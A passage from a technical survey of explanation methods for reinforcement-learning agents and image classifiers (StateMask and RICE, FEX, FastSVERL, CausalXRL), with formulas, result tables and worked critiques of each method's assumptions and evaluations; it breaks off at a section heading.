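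RICE justifies this assumption by arguing that a trained agent should do much better than a random one. This is true over a whole game, but the proof requires it to hold in every state, and it doesn't hold in position A above. Maximising reward there would mask the blunder and keep B, which raises the win rate to 65%, so the explanation would omit the mistake.

The supplement to StateMask had already tested almost the same design under the name PPOMask. It used weak agents, mostly taken from halfway through training. The figures are the differences between the masked and original agents' rewards.

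| Game | StateMask | PPOMask |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 2.6% | 3.9% |
| Penalty shoot-out | 5.3% | 7.5% |
| Connect 4 | 3.1% | 5.8% |
| Breakthrough | 12.9% | 28.6% |

Cheng and colleagues attribute the larger gaps to PPOMask's masked agents outperforming the originals. RICE's own theorem rules this out if its assumption holds, so the original agents must have had states where a random move was better than their own. PPOMask also scored poorly on fidelity for these agents. RICE can still flag some mistakes. In one driving example, it marks the moment when the car cuts across two lanes, well before it hits another vehicle. But the original objective is better for finding an agent's worst decisions, and the 17% saving lost by using it is small.

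### The need for a simulator

StateMask changes the agent's actions and observes the consequences. Unlike editing the image, replacing "brake" with "accelerate" changes what happens on the road, so the method measures how the agent's decision affects the outcome. The agent also continues to see frames that the game could produce.

This requires an environment where actions can be tried and their consequences observed. A log of past play isn't enough, because it doesn't show what would have followed a different action, and trying random actions on a real road would be too dangerous. Cheng and colleagues reply that developers of such agents normally build a simulator for training anyway. That is a fair answer for developers, but an outsider who can only query the agent may not have a simulator. Any error in the simulator also carries over into the explanation.

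When a simulator is available, training a mask network can take fewer steps of play than directly testing every step of a single episode. RICE's mask network for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, learned from 300,000 steps. A HalfCheetah episode has 1,000 steps, and a direct test of each one would randomise the action at that step and play on to the end. With one continuation per test, this would take about 500,000 further steps in total, and a reliable estimate would need many continuations. The two methods could give different results, because the direct tests would measure each step separately, while the mask network replaces many actions together. Even so, no other explainer discussed so far has a per-input alternative that needs as much computation.

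### FEX: hiding features by trial and error

Pan, Moniz and Chawla (2024), in *Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer*, apply the same kind of training to image and text classifiers. Their explainer, FEX, gives each patch $i$ of an image $x$ a probability $g_i(x)$ of staying visible. In the main experiments, it draws five random masks for each training image using these probabilities, and runs the classifier on all five masked images. The score of a mask $m$ that leaves $K_m$ patches visible is

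$$c(m,x)=\frac{f(m\odot x)}{K_m},$$

where $f$ is the probability of the class that the classifier chose for the whole image. A second network, $v(x)$, learns to predict the average score for that image. FEX then makes masks that beat the prediction more likely, and those that fall short less likely:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{m\sim q}\Big[\big(c(m,x)-v(x)\big)\,\nabla\log q(m\mid x)\Big].$$

Here $q(m\mid x)$ is the explainer's probability of drawing mask $m$. The formula is a policy gradient, a basic method for training agents by trial and error. FEX adds PPO's clipping to keep the updates small. The classifier affects the formula only through the number $c$, so FEX never differentiates through the classifier.

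The disadvantage of training from outputs alone is that estimates of each patch's effect are noisy. Suppose an image has 196 patches, each adds the same amount $w$ to the score, and the explainer shows each with probability 1/2. One mask then gives an estimate of a patch's effect that averages $w$ but has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{195}\,w$, about 14 times as large. Averaging away that noise for a single image would take hundreds of masks. A gradient through the classifier, as in gradient-based masks, would give separate information about every patch in one pass.

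FEX needs few masks per image because its network learns from many images. Increasing the number of masks per image from one to five improved its deletion score from 0.338 to 0.322 (lower is better), and using ten did not improve it further. Training on 1.3 million images instead of 50,000 improved the score from 0.357 to 0.322.

### What FEX's scores mean

Pan and colleagues motivate FEX with the "empirical attribution", which divides each mask's output equally among its visible features and sums each feature's shares over all possible masks to get its importance. For the agent that brakes for a car or a red light, if each mask is weighted by the share it gives each visible feature, the car is visible 61% of the time, the light 61% and the cloud 35%.

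However, training maximises the expected score rather than aiming for this average, and the expected score is highest when the explainer always draws a highest-scoring mask. Showing only the car or only the light scores 1, showing both scores 1/2, and showing all three features scores 1/3. A fully trained explainer would therefore show the car alone or the light alone. For the agent that needs both cues, it would show both. FEX can thus distinguish two agents that have the same Shapley values, but it leaves out a redundant cause.

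Dividing by $K_m$ also favours very small masks. A single patch that gives the class a probability of 0.2 scores higher than four patches that together give 0.7, because their score is 0.7/4 = 0.175. In practice, FEX trains for one pass through the data and has a weak term that rewards randomness, so its output probably lies between the average and the single best mask.

Another loss term compares FEX's average score for each class with the classifier's probability for that class. Without this term, the explainer couldn't separate the parts of a picture that supported "golden retriever" from those that supported "Siamese cat", and its deletion score worsened from 0.322 to 0.390.

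### Speed and quality

Pan and colleagues tested FEX on a vision transformer, an image classifier that processes a picture as a grid of patches. They progressively masked patches, as in the FastSHAP tests, and tracked the classifier's accuracy. They masked the most important patches first for the first column, where lower is better, and the least important first for the second, where higher is better. AttLRP is a method for transformers that uses their internal attention weights.

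| Method | Most important first | Least important first | Seconds per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEX, 1.3 million training images | 0.322 | 0.730 | 7.0 |
| FEX, 50,000 training images | 0.357 | 0.689 | 7.0 |
| FastSHAP, 50,000 training images | 0.459 | 0.708 | 11.6 |
| AttLRP | 0.365 | 0.709 | 106.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.428 | 0.722 | 311.9 |
| RISE | 0.504 | 0.723 | 260.2 |
| GradCAM | 0.554 | 0.555 | 14.9 |

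When trained on all its data, FEX ranks first on both measures. When trained on the same 50,000 images as FastSHAP, it does clearly better than FastSHAP on one measure and slightly worse on the other. Pan and colleagues say FastSHAP was too slow to train on the full dataset. That is an advantage for FEX, but it doesn't show which method learns more from the same data. RISE had only 100 queries per image. More queries would probably have improved its maps, but would have made it slower.

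Neither FEX nor FastSHAP depends on stored scores from another method, though the FEX paper claims this as a difference between them. FastSHAP also has a reference value for checking its accuracy, the Shapley value, which FEX's objective lacks.

Training FEX on 1.3 million images took about five hours on one graphics card. By the break-even formula used for FastSHAP, FEX takes less total time than RISE after explaining about 71,000 images, and less than GradCAM after about 2.3 million. Counting queries gives a similar figure for RISE, since training FEX with five masks per image took 6.5 million queries, as many as RISE uses to explain 65,000 images.

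Using fewer altered copies of each training image also reduces training time in *Learn to Rank*. With eight copies instead of sixteen, its explainer trains in about two hours, and the break-even point against ViT-CX falls by more than half, to about 8,500 images.

### Choosing between them

Pan and colleagues tested FEX only on classifiers, but it should also work on an agent whose only visible output is its chosen action. A mask would score $1/K_m$ if the action stayed the same and 0 if it changed. A policy gradient can use this score because it doesn't require differentiating through the agent's output. The term that compares classes would have to be removed, because it needs the model's full set of probabilities.

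FEX feeds its masked images to the fixed model, so there is no second network trained alongside it with which it could develop a code. It can still exploit the model's outputs on unfamiliar images.

| | StateMask | FEX |
|---|---|---|
| What training changes | the agent's actions | the model's input |
| What it measures | total reward | probability of the original class |
| What the model must supply | one action per state | a probability for every class |
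| What else training needs | an environment with rewards | a large set of typical inputs |
| What the finished explainer needs | the current state | the current input |
| What calls for a new explainer | a new agent, opponent, reward or set of rules | a new model or kind of input |

StateMask is harder to reuse than FEX, which depends only on the model and the inputs. A new opponent can make StateMask's old scores wrong even if the agent hasn't changed. For example, a penalty-taker's decisions may matter a great deal against a good goalkeeper and hardly at all against a bad one. Someone with a simulator can use the two methods together, with StateMask picking out the decisive moments in a long game and an input mask then showing what the agent was responding to.

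### Later work

StateMask explains one agent at a time and holds the others fixed, so it can miss moments that depend on several agents together. If either of two defenders could block a shot, randomising one of them doesn't change the outcome. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025) extends the method to teams and looks for jointly critical states. But its agents also share their masked states to learn from one another, so it isn't a method for explaining agents that aren't retrained.

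Cheng and colleagues acknowledge another limitation: a list of important moments may not be the best explanation to show people. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) also perturbs a policy's actions at random and records the total reward, but it uses the results to fit a much simpler causal model of the whole system. The output is a pattern of behaviour that tends to lead to success or failure, which may be easier to act on than highlighted frames from a single game.

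## FastSVERL: Shapley values for agents that act over time

StateMask finds the moments when an agent's choice affects the result, but it doesn't show what the agent was responding to. An input mask shows that, but not whether the response helped the agent. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) connects the two by dividing an agent's reward among the features it observes. The paper's framework is called SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning). Calculating its Shapley values exactly is feasible only for small problems, so FastSVERL trains networks to approximate them.

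### Three questions about a road sign

The extended version of the framework, *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025), separates three questions: which features led the agent to choose a particular action, which contributed to the return (the total reward the agent goes on to collect), and which contribute to a prediction of that return, whether the agent or an observer makes it.

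The Shapley formula is the same for all three. Only the characteristic function differs, which is the function that earlier sections wrote as $v(S)$. Since $s$ now stands for a state, write $C$ for the set of visible features. Let $s'$ be a state drawn from those the agent visits, in proportion to how often it visits them. For actions and predictions,

$$v_{\text{action}}(C)=\mathbb{E}\big[\pi(a\mid s')\,\big|\,s'_C=s_C\big],\qquad v_{\text{predicted}}(C)=\mathbb{E}\big[\hat V(s')\,\big|\,s'_C=s_C\big].$$

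Both are averages over the visited states that match $s$ on the visible features. The first averages the probability of action $a$, and the second averages the predicted return $\hat V$.

Hiding a feature can change the return actually obtained only by changing what the agent does. The third function is therefore

$$v_{\text{return}}(C)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_C}\big[G\mid s\big],$$

where $G$ is the return from $s$ onwards. The modified policy $\mu_C$ uses the probabilities $v_{\text{action}}(C)$ whenever the agent is in $s$, and the original policy everywhere else.

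In Beechey and colleagues' example, a self-driving car reads road signs with two features, an arrow and a distance. The first sign points right and gives 10 miles. The car turns right and meets a second sign, which points left and gives 2 miles. It turns left and arrives. Each turn costs 1 point and arriving earns 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would have led to an equally short route. The values for the first junction are:

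| Quantity | Both visible | Either one visible | Neither visible | Value of arrow | Value of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of turning right | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Return obtained | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted return | 8 | 8 | 8.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The sign determines the turn, but the turn doesn't affect the return. The sign also lowers the prediction, because it shows that the car is at the junction further from its destination. At the second junction, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. When neither feature is visible, the car guesses, its expected return drops from 9 to 4, and each feature gets a Shapley value of 2.5.

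### What the values can't tell us

The distance gets half the credit for the right turn, even though the car ignores it and follows the arrow. On this route, a distance of 10 miles always comes with a right arrow, so either feature is enough to infer the action. For the same reason, FastSHAP's surrogate gives credit to an ignored red light.

If hidden features are instead filled in without regard to the visible ones, the arrow gets 0.5 and the distance 0, which matches what the car responds to. Beechey and colleagues allow this version but prefer to fill in hidden features based on the visible ones, because independent filling can create states that never occur, such as a right arrow at 2 miles, where the policy's output may be meaningless. They also warn that SVERL's values do not reveal causal mechanisms. The return values contain one causal step, since they depend on what would happen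 if the agent acted differently, but the features still get their credit by association.

Separating the questions also reveals a mistake in earlier work, which computed Shapley values for an agent's value function (its predictions of return) and treated them as explanations of its performance. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, an optimal agent always draws, so its prediction is 0 in every position and every square gets a Shapley value of 0, even when the agent must block a line at once. Shapley values for the return obtained are highest for the opponent's two marks in that line. Conversely, in a small gridworld where the best move is always north, Beechey and colleagues found that the vertical coordinate had a Shapley value of −0.5 for the prediction, although knowing it never changes the agent's move or its return.

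For actions and predictions, a feature's Shapley values always average to zero over all the states the agent visits, because each value measures a deviation from the agent's own average. The arrow's value for turning right, for example, is 0.25 at the first junction and −0.25 at the second. This average therefore can't show which features matter most to the agent overall.

### Two networks for actions

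Computing these values exactly means averaging over all states for each of $2^n$ subsets of $n$ features. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced FastSVERL to avoid this. For actions, a first network $\hat\pi_\beta$ receives the state with the features outside $C$ replaced by a value they never take. It learns to predict the agent's action probabilities:

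$$\min_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_{s,a,C}\Big[\big(\pi(a\mid s)-\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s_C)\big)^2\Big].$$

Like FastSHAP's surrogate, the first network learns an average over the states that share the visible features, here the average action probability $v_{\text{action}}(C)$. The second network, the explainer, takes a state and an action and outputs a Shapley value for every feature. It trains on FastSHAP's least-squares loss, with the first network supplying the characteristic function. The same method explains predictions of return, with $\hat V$ in place of the action probabilities.

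As with FastSHAP's surrogate, a log of the states the agent visited and its action probabilities there is enough for training.

### One value function for the return

Explaining the return is harder, because every combination of state and visible features defines a different modified policy, and evaluating each policy is a separate learning problem. Even the smallest test game, with 53 states and 8 features, has $53\times 2^8=13{,}568$ of these problems.

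FastSVERL combines them into one. A single conditioned policy takes the state to be explained, $s_e$, and the visible set $C$ as additional inputs:

$$\hat\pi(a\mid s;s_e,C)=\begin{cases}\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s_C)&\text{if } s=s_e,\\ \pi(a\mid s)&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A single value function $V(s\mid s_e,C)$ then learns the expected return for every combination. After each step, training compares its estimate with the reward $r$ just received plus its estimate for the next state $s'$, discounted by $\gamma$:

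$$\big(r+\gamma V(s'\mid s_e,C)-V(s\mid s_e,C)\big)^2 .$$

The explainer for returns then trains on $V(s_e\mid s_e,C)$, just as the explainer for actions trains on the first network.

The value function can learn from new play under the conditioned policy, with a fresh $s_e$ and $C$ for each step. This play differs from the agent's normal play only when the current state is $s_e$, which is rare if there are many states. The alternative is to learn a value for each action, $Q(s,a\mid s_e,C)$, from the agent's stored training experience. In the smallest game, this converged substantially faster, but it works only if the stored experience includes the relevant actions and their outcomes.

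The general version is necessary because an agent can return to the same state. In one of Beechey and colleagues' gridworlds, an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is and faces the same decision again. From one square, the best move is north, which gives a return of 7. With neither coordinate visible, the agent goes north with probability 6/7 and otherwise wastes a move, so its expected return is 6.83. With only the vertical coordinate visible, the probability of going north drops to 2/3 and the expected return to 6.5. The vertical coordinate therefore has a Shapley value of −1/6 and the horizontal one 1/3. Hiding the vertical coordinate makes no difference while the horizontal one is visible, so the negative value doesn't mean that the agent would do better without the vertical coordinate.

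If an agent can't return to a state within an episode, the conditioned policy is the same as the original policy after the first action, so $v_{\text{return}}(C)$ can be computed as the average of the original policy's action values, weighted by $\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s_C)$. This applies to Mastermind, the main test game, because every guess fills another row of the board. Mastermind is therefore a weak test of the conditioned value function.

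### What the proofs cover

Beechey and Şimşek prove that, for actions and predictions, the first network and the explainer are exact if they reach the lowest possible loss. The proof relies on much the same assumptions as FastSHAP's and again covers only states that the agent visits. The explainer's guarantee also requires a correct characteristic function.

The value function behind the return explanations has no convergence proof, because none is generally known for deep networks trained this way.

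### Checks against exact values

In Mastermind, the player guesses a hidden code and receives clues about how many letters are right. The three digits in each version's name give the code length, the number of guesses and the alphabet size. Beechey and Şimşek compared FastSVERL with exact values in Mastermind-222 (53 states), a gridworld (7 states) and Mastermind-333 (15 features and over 100,000 states). In Mastermind-333, they could compute exact values only for actions and predictions. The return explanations, FastSVERL's main addition to FastSHAP, were therefore checked against exact values only in the two smaller environments.

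In Mastermind-222, all three networks behind the return explanations reached a mean squared error below 0.01 over 20 runs. Whether that error is small depends on the size of the Shapley values. For example, if seeing the board raises the probability of a guess from 0.25 to 1 and eight features share the credit equally, each feature has a value of about 0.09. An explainer that always output zero would then have a mean squared error of about 0.009, which is also below 0.01. The actual errors may be much lower than 0.01, but a relative error would have been more informative.

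Beechey and Şimşek also trained each network twice, once on exact values from the previous step and once on the previous network's estimates. The networks trained on estimates were less accurate. Suppose the first network wrongly predicts a right turn with probability 0.8, instead of 1, when only the distance is visible. A perfect explainer would then give the arrow 0.35 and the distance 0.15, where the exact values are 0.25 each. As with errors in FastSHAP's surrogate, longer training can't correct this. Return explanations are the most exposed to such errors, since the first network and the value function can both introduce errors before the explainer adds its own.

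To see how training scales, Beechey and Şimşek used the Hypercube, an $n$-dimensional gridworld of side length $l$ with $n$ features and $l^n$ states. They counted the updates needed to reach a loss of 0.01. The count grew roughly as a power of the number of states when $n$ was fixed, but adding features made little difference when the number of states was fixed. The first network needed more updates than the explainer, possibly because it must predict a value for every subset of features.

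The finding about features is encouraging, but the choice of target may partly explain it. If the explainer's loss is averaged over features, as in the accuracy tests, a fixed loss target becomes easier to reach as features are added, because the same total credit is spread over more of them. Adding a dimension to a cube with side length 3 also triples the number of states, so in practice more features would still require more training.

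### Larger games without exact answers

Nobody can compute the exact values for three larger versions of Mastermind, so Beechey and Şimşek checked only whether training converges. The table gives the average number of updates over ten runs for explanations of actions.

| Game | Features | Possible states | Updates, first network | Updates, explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastermind-443 | 24 | over 43 million | 1.10 million | 0.73 million |
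| Mastermind-453 | 30 | over 3.5 billion | 1.29 million | 0.78 million |
| Mastermind-463 | 36 | over 280 billion | 1.18 million | 0.71 million |

The number of states grows about 6,500-fold while the number of updates hardly changes. Most of these states never occur, which makes the result less impressive and easier to reconcile with the Hypercube result. Each game has only 81 possible codes. An agent that always makes the same guess in the same position can play only 81 different games of at most six guesses, so it visits at most 486 positions in the largest version. Random exploration in the training data would add more.

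If the agent visits so few positions, a trained explainer is unnecessary. Beechey and Şimşek didn't record running times or compare FastSVERL with sampling separately for each state, so we can't calculate how many explanations it would take before training an explainer used less computation than sampling. But if each update uses 32 states, the 1.9 million updates for the largest game process about 60 million states. A sampling method with 1,000 evaluations per explanation could explain all 486 positions with fewer than half a million evaluations and store the results. A trained explainer would make more sense for an agent that rarely sees the same state twice, but none of the experiments include one.

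As with FastSHAP, convergence is weak evidence that the explanations are accurate. For the return explanations, the explainer's final loss rose from 0.16 in the smallest of the three games to 0.76 in the largest. The higher loss could reflect worse explanations, or only returns that vary more or depend more on combinations of features.

Beechey and Şimşek illustrate the result with one position from Mastermind-463, in which the agent is about to guess CCCB. Guesses two to four have the most influence, and the first guess is neutral. They advise against over-interpreting this pattern, but say it appears to match a logical strategy because the first guess is now redundant.

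The first guess, AACA, isn't redundant. The second guess, CCCC, had three letters right. The third and fourth, CBCC and BCCC, each had two letters in the right place and two in the wrong place. These clues leave two possible codes, CCCB and CCBC. Only the first guess, which had one letter in the right place, rules out CCBC.

The explainer may be wrong here, or its output may be close to the exact Shapley values. An agent with fixed habits might make these later guesses only after that particular first clue. The later guesses would then reveal the first clue, and the first row would add little information. We can't tell which explanation is right without the exact values.

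### Data from other policies

Someone may want to explain an agent without letting it act again, using only a log collected under other policies, such as earlier versions of the agent during training. Beechey and Şimşek reweight each logged step by how likely the current policy $\pi$ was to take the logged action, compared with the policy $\pi_t$ that took it:

$$\text{weight}=\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t)} .$$

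In Mastermind-222, the first network was more accurate with these weights than without them, but less accurate than with data from the agent itself. In the gridworld, the weights helped only when they were divided by their sum in each batch. Without that step, the results were worse than with no weights. Limiting the weights to a narrow range, a common way to reduce noise, also made the results worse.

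It is unclear why the weights help. They are meant to make the log resemble the states the current agent visits, but as long as the old policy sometimes tried every action the current one might take, on average they leave the mix of states unchanged and only add noise. For example, suppose the old policy turned left or right with equal probability in some state, and the current policy always turns left. The weight is 2 when the old policy went left and 0 when it went right, so it averages 1, even if the current agent never visits this state. The added noise is consistent with the poor result without normalisation.

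The mix of states matters because it determines what the hidden features might have been. Suppose the car's log also contains a sign that points left at 10 miles, and that all three signs are equally common. A distance of 10 now goes with a right turn only half the time. At the first junction, the arrow's value for turning right rises from 0.25 to 0.58 and the distance's falls from 0.25 to 0.08, even though the agent hasn't changed. An explainer for a fixed agent can therefore go out of date when the agent starts visiting different states, and the same log can't serve every purpose.

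### An agent that keeps learning

When the policy changes, the explainer needs updating too. Beechey and Şimşek trained an agent and its explanation networks side by side on the same data, updating the explanation networks 1, 2, 10 or 50 times for each update of the agent. Throughout training, they measured the error of the explanations of predicted return in Mastermind-222.

The error started low in all cases, because the untrained agent's predictions hardly depended on the features and the untrained explainer's output was also near zero. It then rose sharply with one or two updates, as the agent's play suddenly improved, but stayed relatively low with 10 or 50. The other kinds of explanation showed a similar pattern, except that the errors for explanations of actions in the gridworld were small at every update rate.

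Keeping the explanations current during rapid learning thus took about ten times as many updates as training the agent. A slowly changing agent might need fewer. These experiments don't show whether an old explainer is a useful starting point for a new version of a finished agent, because they don't compare it with training from scratch. The explainer needs no further updates if the agent is fixed and keeps visiting the same states.

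### Skipping the first network

Training the first network takes at least as many updates as training the explainer. Beechey and Şimşek therefore tried replacing its output with a single sample. For each training state $s$ and visible set $C$, they draw one stored state $s'$ with the same visible values and use the agent's action probability there:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\pi(a\mid s')-v_{\text{action}}(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in C}\phi_i(s,a)\Big)^2\Big].$$

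The sample is noisy but unbiased, so the best explainer is the same, as with the noisy scores in *Stochastic Amortization*. (The proof treats the two losses as equal, though they differ by a constant.)

In Mastermind-222, this version finished training before the two-network version had started on its explainer. It roughly halved the total number of updates and was as accurate as an explainer trained on the exact characteristic function. Results in the gridworld and Mastermind-333 were similar. Beechey and Şimşek call these findings preliminary. The saving was minimal for return explanations because most of the computation goes into the value function, which is still necessary.

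The shortcut also depends on finding stored states that match exactly, which is easy with letters on a Mastermind board but not with continuous measurements such as speed. If no two stored states share a value for any continuous feature, each state matches only itself. Any one feature then appears to reveal the action completely, so all features get equal credit whatever the agent responds to. Beechey and Şimşek name continuous states as a challenge for FastSVERL in general, and suggest learning a model of which states the agent visits, which would again mean training a second network.

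## CausalXRL: a causal graph learned beside the agent

CausalXRL learns a causal model from recordings of a trained agent's play. The model represents how the variables in a game affect one another, so users can answer many different questions with it, such as what would have happened if the agent had built one more barracks. Most of the explainers described so far return a mask or a list of scores for each observation, and neither is enough to answer that question.

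### A causal model of a small game

A structural causal model has an equation for each variable:

$$X_j := f_j(\mathrm{Pa}_j,\,U_j).$$

$\mathrm{Pa}_j$ stands for the parents of $X_j$, the variables that affect it directly, and $U_j$ stands for influences from outside the model. The causal graph has an arrow from each parent to its child.

Suppose an agent in a war game has one barracks and can build another. Let $A$ be 1 if it builds and 0 if not, $B$ the number of barracks, $S$ the number of soldiers, and $D$ the number of enemy units destroyed, which is the reward. The enemy's strength $E$ comes from outside the model:

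$$B:=1+A,\qquad S:=2B,\qquad D:=\max(0,\,S-E).$$

In one game, the agent chooses to build and destroys one enemy unit, so $B=2$, $S=4$ and $D=1$. The chain of arrows explains why it builds. Building adds a barracks, the barracks adds two soldiers, and the extra soldiers make it possible to destroy an enemy unit.

To find out what would have happened with $A=0$, we use the actual result to work out that $E=3$, then recalculate with $A=0$. This gives one barracks, two soldiers and no enemy losses. If we instead replace the equation for soldiers with $S:=6$, enemy losses rise to 3, but the agent still has two barracks. If we had only observed six soldiers in some other game, we would have inferred three barracks.

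Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, call these three activities imagining, doing and seeing. Watching another agent play is only seeing, so answering questions about doing or imagining from a recording requires extra assumptions.

The chain also isn't necessarily the agent's reason for building, because no equation here determines $A$. An agent that builds a barracks whenever it has the resources, whatever the enemy does, would have the same chain.

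### From a hand-drawn graph to a learned one

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) introduced action influence models, in which each arrow of the causal graph belongs to a particular action. Its main example is an agent with four actions and nine state variables in StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game. People draw the graph, and regression on the agent's training experience supplies the equations.

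The model explains why the agent took an action by following the chain of arrows from that action to the reward. It explains why the agent didn't take another action by comparing the chains for the two actions. For example, the agent built a supply depot instead of a barracks because it had one depot, while the model's best conditions for building a barracks included three.

In one study, 120 people watched short clips and predicted the agent's next action. Those who had seen causal explanations scored 10.90 out of 16 on average, compared with 8.53 for those who had seen only video. Answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8. The explanations had no significant effect on trust.

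The model itself predicted the StarCraft agent's actions with up to 94.7% accuracy. It chooses the action whose equation predicts the largest change, assuming that the agent plays nearly optimally. This may work well for a good agent, but it would miss a bad habit. A follow-up by the same group, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), acknowledges that the equations model the environment, so they show why an action would be a good idea rather than why the agent chose it. It therefore adds a small decision tree that imitates the agent, and it keeps only the variables in the tree's rule that are also on the causal chain.

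Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, removed the need to draw the graph by hand. Write $u$ for all current state and action variables, and $v_j$ for a variable at the next step. Their method draws an arrow from $u_i$ to $v_j$ if $u_i$ still helps to predict $v_j$ when all the other current variables are known:

$$u_i\to v_j\quad\text{if}\quad u_i\not\perp v_j\mid u_{-i}.$$

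In a test environment with a known structure, the full method recovered 99.3% of the dependencies for each action. A version that skipped this step and relied on a network's attention weights recovered 90.0%. In a StarCraft task that rewards producing marines, according to the resulting chain, the agent built supply depots because they allowed it to build barracks, which produced six marines four steps later.

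The learned graph had no arrow from workers to money, although workers collect the money in this game. Yu and colleagues say this happened because the agent had not explored enough of what happens when it builds more workers. The graph can therefore miss a real effect if the recordings do not show it.

*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a more recent example, which also learns how states and actions determine the next state. Its explanations varied 82% less across similar states than random explanations did, but this test is easy to pass, since an explanation that never changed would not vary at all.

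### How CausalXRL draws its arrows

Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) object in *CausalXRL* that tying each arrow to one action doesn't suit strategy games, where many units act at once. Their main example is MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game on a 16-by-16 grid. Each square has 27 features, so the full state contains 6,912 numbers. Experts choose a much smaller set of variables, the number of units of each type on each side.

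The appendix proposes that experts choose variables for other complex environments by suggesting candidates independently, debating them while watching the same replay clips, and then voting. It reports no results from this procedure.

CausalXRL records the counts $\kappa$ whenever they change during play. For each ordered pair of variables, it uses Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), which add up many small decision trees and estimate their own uncertainty. The BART model $f$ predicts the next change in variable $i$ from variable $j$ and the others. The estimated effect of $j$ on $i$ is

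$$\tau_{ji}=f(\kappa_j=1,\,\kappa_{\text{rest}})-f(\kappa_j=0,\,\kappa_{\text{rest}}).$$

The counts are standardised, so 0 means average and 1 means one standard deviation above average. CausalXRL draws an arrow if the central 95% of the estimates lies entirely above or below zero.

A global graph summarises all the recorded games. A local graph describes a single state and labels each arrow with a strength. It uses the same trained models, so explaining a new state takes no further training. Building the MicroRTS graph also requires very little access to the agent, because anyone with replays can count the units.

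In one local graph, the agent plays blue and its red opponent is producing Heavies, a strong close-combat unit. Arrows run from blue barracks to blue Ranged units, which attack from a distance, and then to a reduction in red Heavies. Zhang and colleagues read this chain as the agent's strategy, and a Ranged unit from the new barracks later destroyed a Heavy. They also followed an arrow from blue Heavies to red Heavies, simulated producing more blue Heavies, and saw one destroy a red Heavy. But a single kill is weak evidence of an average effect, since the red unit might have died anyway.

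Some arrows depend on the cut-off. In a sensitivity test, widening the interval from 90% to 95% removed five arrows. Widening it to 99% removed three more, including both arrows in a loop where blue Heavies and blue Ranged units each reduce the other.

### The game's rules or the agent's habits?

Suppose a barracks can train one soldier per step if the agent orders it to. One agent with a barracks orders a soldier in 90% of steps, and another does so in 10%. Having a barracks therefore adds 0.9 soldiers per step for the first agent and 0.1 for the second, although the rules of the game are the same. In general, if the agent's action $a$ depends only on $B$, the chance of a new soldier is

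$$P(S'\mid B)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid B)\,P(S'\mid B,a).$$

The first factor is the agent's policy, and the second is the game's rules.

Yu and colleagues include the action among the known variables in their test, which isolates the second factor. They prove that the arrows then don't depend on the policy, assuming that the next-step variables arise independently given the current ones and that no effects cancel out by coincidence. The arrows describe the environment, and the agent's decisions enter only when the model simulates a chain of future steps.

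The unit counts in CausalXRL don't include actions, so its arrows combine the rules with the habits of both players.

| Arrow in MicroRTS | What it may reflect |
|---|---|
| Blue barracks → more blue Ranged | the rule that barracks produce them, and the agent's choice to order them |
| Blue Ranged → fewer red Heavies | combat rules, and both players' tactics |
| Blue Heavies → fewer blue Ranged | a shared budget, and the agent's priorities |

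Zhang and colleagues call their graphs surrogates for the policy's behaviour, not a record of its internal reasoning. This is reasonable for games against the opponent in the recordings, a program that won a MicroRTS competition in 2020. But as with StateMask's scores, a different opponent could change some of the arrows, and the graph doesn't show which ones.

Sometimes the environment makes it possible to separate its effects from the policy's. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, an agent that swings a pendulum upright earned more reward when it swung clockwise than anticlockwise. The physics and the starting positions were symmetric, so the difference had to come from the policy.

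### Hidden common causes

CausalXRL treats its estimates as causal effects by assuming conditional ignorability, which means that nothing outside the recorded variables affects both the supposed cause and its effect. Zhang and colleagues justify this assumption by stating that their variables include everything relevant about the state. That is plausible for a simple environment with a few measurements. In MicroRTS, however, the agent sees every unit's position, which the recorded counts leave out.

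Suppose the agent has Ranged units exactly when a red army is close to the blue base. Blue loses a worker in 80% of steps when the army is close and in 20% when it isn't, and the Ranged units don't affect these losses. The recording will show a worker lost in 80% of steps with Ranged units and in 20% without them. CausalXRL could then draw an arrow from Ranged units to worker losses, although giving the agent more Ranged units wouldn't change how often it loses workers.

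Adding the army's distance as a variable would not be enough. This agent always has Ranged units when the army is close, so the recording contains no cases where the army is close and those units are absent. BART would still produce an estimate, but only by extrapolating. Yu and colleagues added noise to the actions when they recorded a lunar-landing agent, which makes such gaps less likely. The pendulum study perturbed every action at random, so no hidden cause could explain the relationship between the perturbations and the reward. This justifies causal claims only about actions, not about variables such as unit counts.

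CausalXRL accounts for one common cause, elapsed time, by including it as an input, because many counts grow together as a game goes on. But in the paper's formula, the inputs leave out the current value of the variable whose change the model predicts. Red can lose many Heavies only if it has many. If the agent trains Ranged units in response to Heavies, it will have the most Ranged units when red has the most Heavies to lose, and the model will attribute to them kills made by other units. Adding the missing count would be easy, since it is already in the recording.

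Positions are harder to add because describing them takes many more variables. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that CausalXRL relies on experts to choose the variables, and that learning and displaying a graph with hundreds of them remain difficult. The number of ordered pairs grows from 182 with 14 variables to 89,700 with 300. Recording more of the state makes a hidden common cause less likely but makes the graph harder to read.

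### Predicting actions in four environments

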